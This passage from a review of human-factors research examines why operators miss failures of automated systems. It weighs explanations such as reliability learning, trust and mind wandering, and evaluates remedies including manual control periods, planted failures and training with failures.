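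These students also had a much easier time learning than the people in the gauge experiments. They had one task, saw the right answer after every decision, and were asked about the aid's reliability up to 160 times, so they had to keep thinking about it. A commitment might develop only when people aren't asked about reliability.

### Following reliability that alternates

The delta rule can also show what an operator would learn from the 1993 automation, with 16 malfunctions a block. The calculation assumes for now that the operator sees what happens to every malfunction. The table gives the average estimate at the end of each kind of block, once the pattern has settled.

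| Learning rate | End of a high block (true reliability 87.5%) | End of a low block (true reliability 56.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 76% | 68% |
| 0.10 | 83% | 61% |
| 0.35 | 87% | 56% |

A slow learner's estimate never gets close to either true value. A fast learner's estimate gets close to both on average, but it is unstable, because a single failure would lower it from 90% to about 59%.

This lag explains why, in the Toronto results, people with alternating automation caught more failures than the constant-high group even when both groups' automation was 87.5% reliable. A slow learner enters a high-reliability block thinking the automation is 68% reliable and leaves thinking it is 76% reliable, so they have more reason to check than someone whose automation has always been 87.5% reliable.

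By the same logic, people with alternating automation should check less than the constant-low group in low-reliability blocks, because they still remember that the automation did better in the previous block. In the Toronto study they didn't do worse than that group, though the comparison was inconclusive, and in the 1993 study they did better than it over the whole session. People's estimates of constant automation's reliability settle, on average, at the true value, so if people checked according to their estimates alone, the alternating group should still fall between the constant-low and constant-high groups.

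If operators don't see every outcome, the comparison changes, because people who miss failures overrate the automation. At the 1993 detection rates, alternating automation would have seemed about 76% reliable to the people using it, because they caught most of its failures. Constant-high automation would have seemed about 95% reliable and constant-low about 80%. The alternating group would then have had more reason to check than either of the others.

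This creates a loop in which catching failures gives people a reason to keep watching, while missing them makes watching seem unnecessary. The loop could maintain a gap in detection between the groups for two hours and perhaps widen it. It can't explain how the gap began, since on this account the alternating group is more suspicious only because it already catches more failures. In the first few blocks, the constant-low group had at least as many failures to learn from.

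Unlike the constant-low group, the alternating group used automation whose reliability changed. That points to the fourth explanation in the table, keeping up with change. If someone takes a good look at constant automation and then stops checking it, their estimate of its reliability is still right an hour later, but with alternating automation the estimate can be wrong by 31 percentage points in the next block.

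Strickland and colleagues suggest something close to the other half of this explanation. Busy operators, they say, may stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on what they already believe about it, because tracking takes effort. People with only the gauges to watch lose nothing by looking, so they would keep looking whether or not the automation's reliability changed, while people with three tasks would look only when there was something to learn.

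This account fits the 1993 results better than the others do, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two-kernel rule describes how people revise an estimate after seeing an outcome, but it doesn't include how they decide whether to look. It is also unclear whether people in the 1993 experiment noticed that the reliability was changing. Experimenters could find out by asking people to estimate the reliability after each block of the three-task simulation. Because the question might remind people to check, they should ask only half of each group and compare the two halves' detection rates.

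### Trust

A person's estimate of reliability is one part of trust. If constant reliability made people complacent by raising their trust, they should rate their trust higher when reliability is constant, and people who trust the automation more should catch fewer failures.

The Toronto replication, *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004), tested both predictions. Its 24 participants rated their trust in the automation on a 10-point scale after each of the four sessions. The ratings did not differ significantly among the reliability conditions or change significantly over time. But Bagheri and Jamieson put the power of the test at only 0.3, so it had a 70% chance of missing the effect they were looking for. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that constant reliability leaves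 trust unchanged.

People who reported more trust detected fewer failures (r = −0.39) and left longer gaps between looks at the gauges (r = 0.34). Both correlations are modest, with trust accounting for about 15% of the variation in detection and 12% of the variation in gaps. The published p-values overstate the certainty of these correlations if they were calculated by treating each person's repeated ratings as independent. If each of the 24 people counted as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with detection would run from about −0.69 to +0.02.

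Even a well-established correlation between trust and missed failures would not show which causes the other. Trust may lead people to monitor the system less and so miss more failures. But the system also seems more reliable to people who miss more of its failures, so they may trust it more. Ratings taken after each session can't easily separate these two explanations. A better design would collect a trust rating before each block and test whether it predicts detection in that block after controlling for detection in the previous block.

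The same participants rated their confidence in each task. The constant-high group was the least confident about monitoring the gauges, although the differences among the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that these people suspected they were missing failures, since they knew the automation was imperfect but saw it fail only rarely. This doesn't fit well with complacency in the everyday sense of self-satisfaction, because they apparently had some idea that they were monitoring badly.

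Bailey and Scerbo also found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well, but only when they pooled their two studies. Pooling makes a weak link easier to detect because the sample is larger. It can also create a link if people in one study both trusted the automation more and monitored it less well for some other reason, so this is supporting evidence at best.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army report, found that neither military pilots' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in a particular automated system predicted how much they used that system. Seventeen serving aviators worked on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in which they could hand any of four tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. They filled in a questionnaire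 about their general trust in technology before the test and another about this automation after each trial. Scores on the first questionnaire did predict scores on the second.

The pilots' task and workload mattered more. They handed tracking and fuel management over to the automation more readily than the other tasks, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict what pilots will do.

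With only 17 people, the experiment could have missed a real relationship. A simple correlation between a questionnaire score and use would have to be about 0.63 to have an 80% chance of being detected in a sample this small, and the correlations from Toronto were much smaller. The experiment also measured how long people kept the automation on, not whether they noticed its failures. Time in use doesn't show how closely people monitor automation, since someone can use it all the time while checking it constantly, or use it rarely and never check it.

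Trust might therefore contribute to complacency, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains the difference between constant and alternating reliability. It could explain the difference only if constant reliability changed trust, and the one experiment here that tested this was too small to detect such a change reliably.

### Mind wandering

People who miss a failure may be thinking about something else. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether reliable automation encourages mind wandering. They expected it would, because complacent operators have attention to spare for private thoughts.

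Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft round obstacles on a radar screen. On one day the autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 encounters (40%), and on another day in five (7%). The volunteers clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre and pressed another button if they saw that the aircraft was going to hit something. About every two minutes, they answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had just been.

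Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first 10 minutes of the session to 47% in the last 10. Their frequency did not depend significantly on the autopilot's reliability (p = 0.52). The volunteers trusted the unreliable autopilot less and found it more mentally demanding to supervise, so they had clearly noticed the difference. Their trust was not related to how much their minds wandered.

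The reliable autopilot made its first error on the 24th encounter, after roughly 18 minutes, by which time the unreliable one had made about ten. Those 18 minutes should have been a good opportunity for people's minds to wander, if a clean record were enough to cause it. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, although having everyone supervise both autopilots made the comparison more sensitive than one between two groups of eight.

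Mind wandering could still make people worse at monitoring. When the volunteers reported it, their pupils were smaller and they rated the work as less demanding. Gouraud and colleagues take both as signs that the volunteers were less engaged with the task. But if mind wandering increases over time at about the same rate whatever the automation does, it resembles a vigilance decrement and can't explain a difference between the groups.

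It also fits poorly with the effect of competing tasks. The volunteers' only task was to supervise the autopilot, and their minds were wandering in a third to a half of the reports. The people who watched only the gauges in 1993 may have daydreamed just as much, but they still caught nearly every failure. Perhaps a person looking at the display can notice a shifted pointer within 10 seconds even while thinking about something else.

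Gouraud and colleagues varied the level of reliability but did not include an autopilot that alternated between good and bad periods. If change itself holds people's attention, unrelated thoughts should be less common with such an autopilot than with a steady one that makes the same number of errors. Researchers could test this with the same on-screen question.

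## Returning control to the operator and training with failures

If variable reliability keeps people watching, a designer could deliberately make automation less reliable some of the time. But the automation would then miss more faults, and the operator would not catch all of them.

### Making the automation less reliable

At the 1993 detection rates, alternating automation and its operators together detected about 95% of malfunctions. People with constant automation caught 33% of its failures, so constant automation does equally well when

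*R* + (1 − *R*) × 0.33 = 0.949

The break-even reliability is about 92%. If a machine already catches more malfunctions than that, replacing it with the alternating automation of 1993 would let more through while it is working. People might catch a smaller share of failures as reliability rises, but even if they caught none, the break-even point would rise only to 95%.

The calculation assumes that laboratory detection rates carry over to real equipment, but those rates differ even between laboratories. At Banaras, people caught 59% of failures with alternating automation and about 41% with constant automation. Those rates put the break-even point at only 80%, and the constant automation there was 87.5% reliable. About 7% of malfunctions therefore got past both the constant automation and its operators, compared with 12% for alternating automation. Judging by the larger experiment, making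 the machine less reliable would have done harm.

A designer could also vary the reliability by less. If people caught 82% of failures instead of 33%, the automation could fail up to 3.7 times as often before joint detection got worse. Automation that is 99% reliable could then alternate between 99% and about 94%. But the experiments alternated between levels 31 points apart, so they don't show whether a five-point change would keep operators watching. With 16 malfunctions every 10 minutes, there would be about one automation failure an hour in the good periods and one every 10 minutes in the bad ones.

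Variable reliability is more useful after a complete failure, when the operator has to catch everything. Suppose that people used to alternating automation kept their whole 49-point advantage after it stopped working. This is probably generous, since in 1993 the constant group improved once the automation stopped working. While the automation works, alternating automation lets through about 4.4 more malfunctions in every 100 than constant automation at 99%. The advantage after a failure would outweigh those extra misses only if the automation were out of action more than 8% of the time, or about five minutes in every hour. The case for variable reliability would be stronger if a fault missed during a complete failure did much more damage than one missed at other times.

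### Planted failures

A safer way to vary what the operator sees is to simulate failures without changing the automation. The software could shift a pointer under a green light while the engine runs normally, then record whether the operator responds.

Suppose the automation is 99% reliable and the software plants two failures in one 10-minute block and seven in the next. To the operator, this looks much like the alternating automation in the 1993 study. If planting failures raised detection of the real ones from 33% to 82%, the number of malfunctions that nobody caught would fall from 6.7 to 1.8 in every 1,000, without making the automation less reliable.

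Planted failures also allow feedback, because the software has a record of each one and could immediately report any that the operator missed. Nobody can tell an operator about a real failure that both the operator and the automation missed. With feedback, operators who overlook failures would have less reason to think the automation rarely fails.

Planted failures mainly burden the operator. Each one takes a look and a key press away from other tasks, and its false reading could hide a true one for several seconds. Operators might also start to assume that any odd reading is fake. Laboratory experiments can't easily measure this risk, because all their failures are artificial and participants have no reason to distinguish real failures from planted ones. A useful test would be to tell participants that some failures are planted, as operators in a real control room would soon find out, and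 then compare their responses to the two kinds.

### Returning the gauges to manual control

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) varied the operator's role instead of the automation's reliability. People did the three flight tasks in three 30-minute sessions with automated gauges. In one group, everyone took over the gauges by hand for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. A control group kept the automation throughout.

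Morrison's progress report contains two earlier accounts of what appears to be the same experiment. One gives the sample as 18 non-pilots, which would be six in each group. All three groups detected about 35% of failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups averaged about 62%. People in the 1993 experiment had detected just over 75% of malfunctions by hand, so 10 minutes of manual work seems to have reversed about two-thirds of the drop in detection under automation.

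Giving a manual period only to people whose detection rate was below 57% worked about as well as giving one to everyone. The comparison is weak, though, because most people were probably well below that standard, so the two groups may have had almost the same treatment.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. According to the second account, detection was about 60% in the first 10 minutes after the automation returned, against roughly 30% in the control group, and the gap shrank from then on. If detection started at 60% and fell, it can't have averaged 62% over the remaining 40 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues report significantly better detection over the later blocks, so the benefit probably lasted more than 10 minutes, but it was fading.

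The gain from a manual block would probably fade somewhat if people learn to respond by responding, as they do in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. In the simplest version of this learning, someone who caught 12 faults in a manual block would lose most of the gain during the next 14 automatic corrections. Automation that is 87.5% reliable makes that many corrections in only about 10 minutes.

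A period of manual control also reminds people that the gauges matter. If the reminder caused most of the improvement in monitoring, an occasional message on the screen might work as well and take almost no effort. Testing a group that received the message but kept its automation would show whether it does.

Pilots also benefit from a period of manual control. In Morrison's report, eight pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions manually and about 55% of failures with automation, a smaller drop than non-pilots showed. After a manual period, pilots detected significantly more failures than pilots whose automation had stayed on.

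Another group of non-pilots had two manual periods, one each in the second and third sessions. They detected failures significantly better after these periods than before the first one. The researchers suggested that repeated manual periods could keep monitoring efficient indefinitely, but the experiment lasted only about two hours, so it is limited evidence for such a long-term effect.

### What a manual period costs

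The automation detects no malfunctions while the operator monitors the gauges manually. The table estimates the size of this effect, using 16 malfunctions per block, a manual detection rate of 75%, and a rise in detection of automation failures from 35% to 62% after the manual period. It assumes that these rates are the same at every level of reliability.

| Automation reliability | Extra malfunctions missed during the manual block | Fewer missed in each later block | Later blocks needed to recover the loss |
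|---|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | None (0.6 fewer) | 1.9 | None |
| 87.5% | 2.7 | 0.54 | 5 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 0.04 | 90 |

With unreliable automation, the benefit of a manual period outweighs its drawbacks immediately. At 87.5% reliability, the benefit would have to stay at full strength for 50 minutes to outweigh them, but in the experiment it was already fading within 40. At 99%, it would have to last 15 hours. Manual periods therefore have the same problem as deliberately unreliable automation.

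The automation could stay on in the background during the manual period and correct a fault only if the operator had not done so within, say, eight seconds. The operator would still get the practice, and few faults would go uncorrected. Operators who knew about this backup might rely on it, so an experiment would have to check whether the practice still improved their monitoring.

Returning a task to manual control also worsens performance on the other tasks. In an experiment in Morrison's report, 24 non-pilots alternated between 10 minutes of doing all three tasks by hand and 10 minutes with one of them automated. Automating the gauges improved performance on the other two tasks by about 0.27 standard deviations, so handing the gauges back should lower it by about as much for as long as the manual period lasts. The benefit of automation shrank with practice, and the drop from losing it presumably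 would too.

Frequent switching might also harm performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, a 2013 paper, argues that the disruption from hand-overs makes switching control back and forth a problem in the long run. The 24 non-pilots showed no such disruption when they switched every 10 minutes. In another experiment in the Navy report, people could hand over the tracking task for two minutes at a time, and did so up to ten times in 20 minutes. They performed worse the more often control changed hands. The analysis was preliminary, and people who were struggling may have asked for help more often. To limit that problem, the researchers also imposed each person's pattern of switches on someone else. Switching seemed to harm performance less when people chose the moment themselves.

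### Shorter manual periods

In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) tested whether five minutes of manual control would be enough. Fifty-four undergraduates worked through four 25-minute sessions. Half of them took over the gauges for five minutes after about 20 minutes of automation, and the other half kept the automation on. The automation was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable, with nine people from each half at each level.

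People detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they had manual control, but the improvement disappeared once the automation came back. Better detection during the manual periods is just the usual advantage of working by hand, so the remedy did not achieve its purpose of improving how people monitor the automation.

This is a more serious setback than a null result from a small sample. With 27 people in each half, the experiment should have had a good chance of detecting an overall gain as large as the earlier experiment's 27 points, if people varied about as much as they did at Banaras. However, the gain may have been smaller for some participants, because automation that is only 30% reliable already leaves most of the work to the operator, so a manual period changes little.

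A five-minute manual period may also be too short. If malfunctions came at the 1993 rate, people would have had about eight to find instead of 16. An experiment that gave some people five minutes and others 10, with the same automation, could test whether the length explains the different results. There is little sign that the manual periods wore people out, because workload ratings differed between Jones's two groups in the first session but not over the sessions as a whole.

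### Sharing the task

Designers could avoid switching by always leaving part of the job with the operator. When Navy researchers tried this with the gauges, the operator had to notice each fault and then decide whether to correct it or leave it to the automation. According to Morrison, this increased workload and left people with a relatively poor awareness of what the automation was doing. The added workload suggests that deciding who should correct a fault can take as much effort as correcting it.

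Leaving people the later steps of a job did not make them check more either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students on the simulated spacecraft with one of three aids or none. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the repair once the student agreed. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three. Students with the most automated aid had more trouble when they returned to working by hand, so leaving people some of the work may preserve skill even if it doesn't improve checking. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in checking.

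### Training with failures

Letting operators experience automation failures during training has worked better. It also has a practical advantage over the other remedies, because the automation can fail in a simulator without putting anyone at risk.

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people on a similar spacecraft simulation with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid fail on rare occasions during training. Manzey and colleagues report that people who had never seen it fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking the readings needed to confirm them.

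Better checking should lead to fewer wrong decisions, but this experiment was too small to establish this. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it, probably five of the 24. If each group had 12 people, the difference would have been significant only if all five were in the group trained without failures.

Experiencing failures in training may also protect people mainly against the same kind of failure. Seeing the aid miss faults in training helped Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's students catch the first fault it missed in the test, but Manzey and colleagues report that 75% of the participants in that study followed a wrong diagnosis. Even if every student without such training followed it, about half of those with the training must have too. Training would therefore need to include wrong advice as well as missing advice.

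More checking would not prevent every error. Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people follow wrong advice because they do not look at all the evidence, while others look at it but discount it or do not take it in.

In the experiment with missed faults, the trained students opened about five extra readings each minute, which took time from their two other tasks. The extra checking is worth the time if it helps them catch a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed.

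In the larger experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the benefit of having experienced an earlier error seemed to last about two hours, but both errors came in the same session. An airline or power plant would need to know whether the benefit lasts for months. Researchers could test this by bringing trained people back after different intervals and having the automation fail once.

### Practising how to divide attention

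Another approach is to train people to divide their attention better. In *variable-priority training*, people practise all their tasks together but prioritise a different one in each run. They can learn how much their performance on each task drops when they look away from it.

In 2000 Ulla Metzger and three colleagues tested training with failures as a remedy for complacency, measuring eye movements as well as performance. They found only a trend towards improvement. The idea deserves a larger test, because participants in the 1993 study whose automation had constant reliability could probably have looked at the gauges more often, and this training might teach people when to do so.
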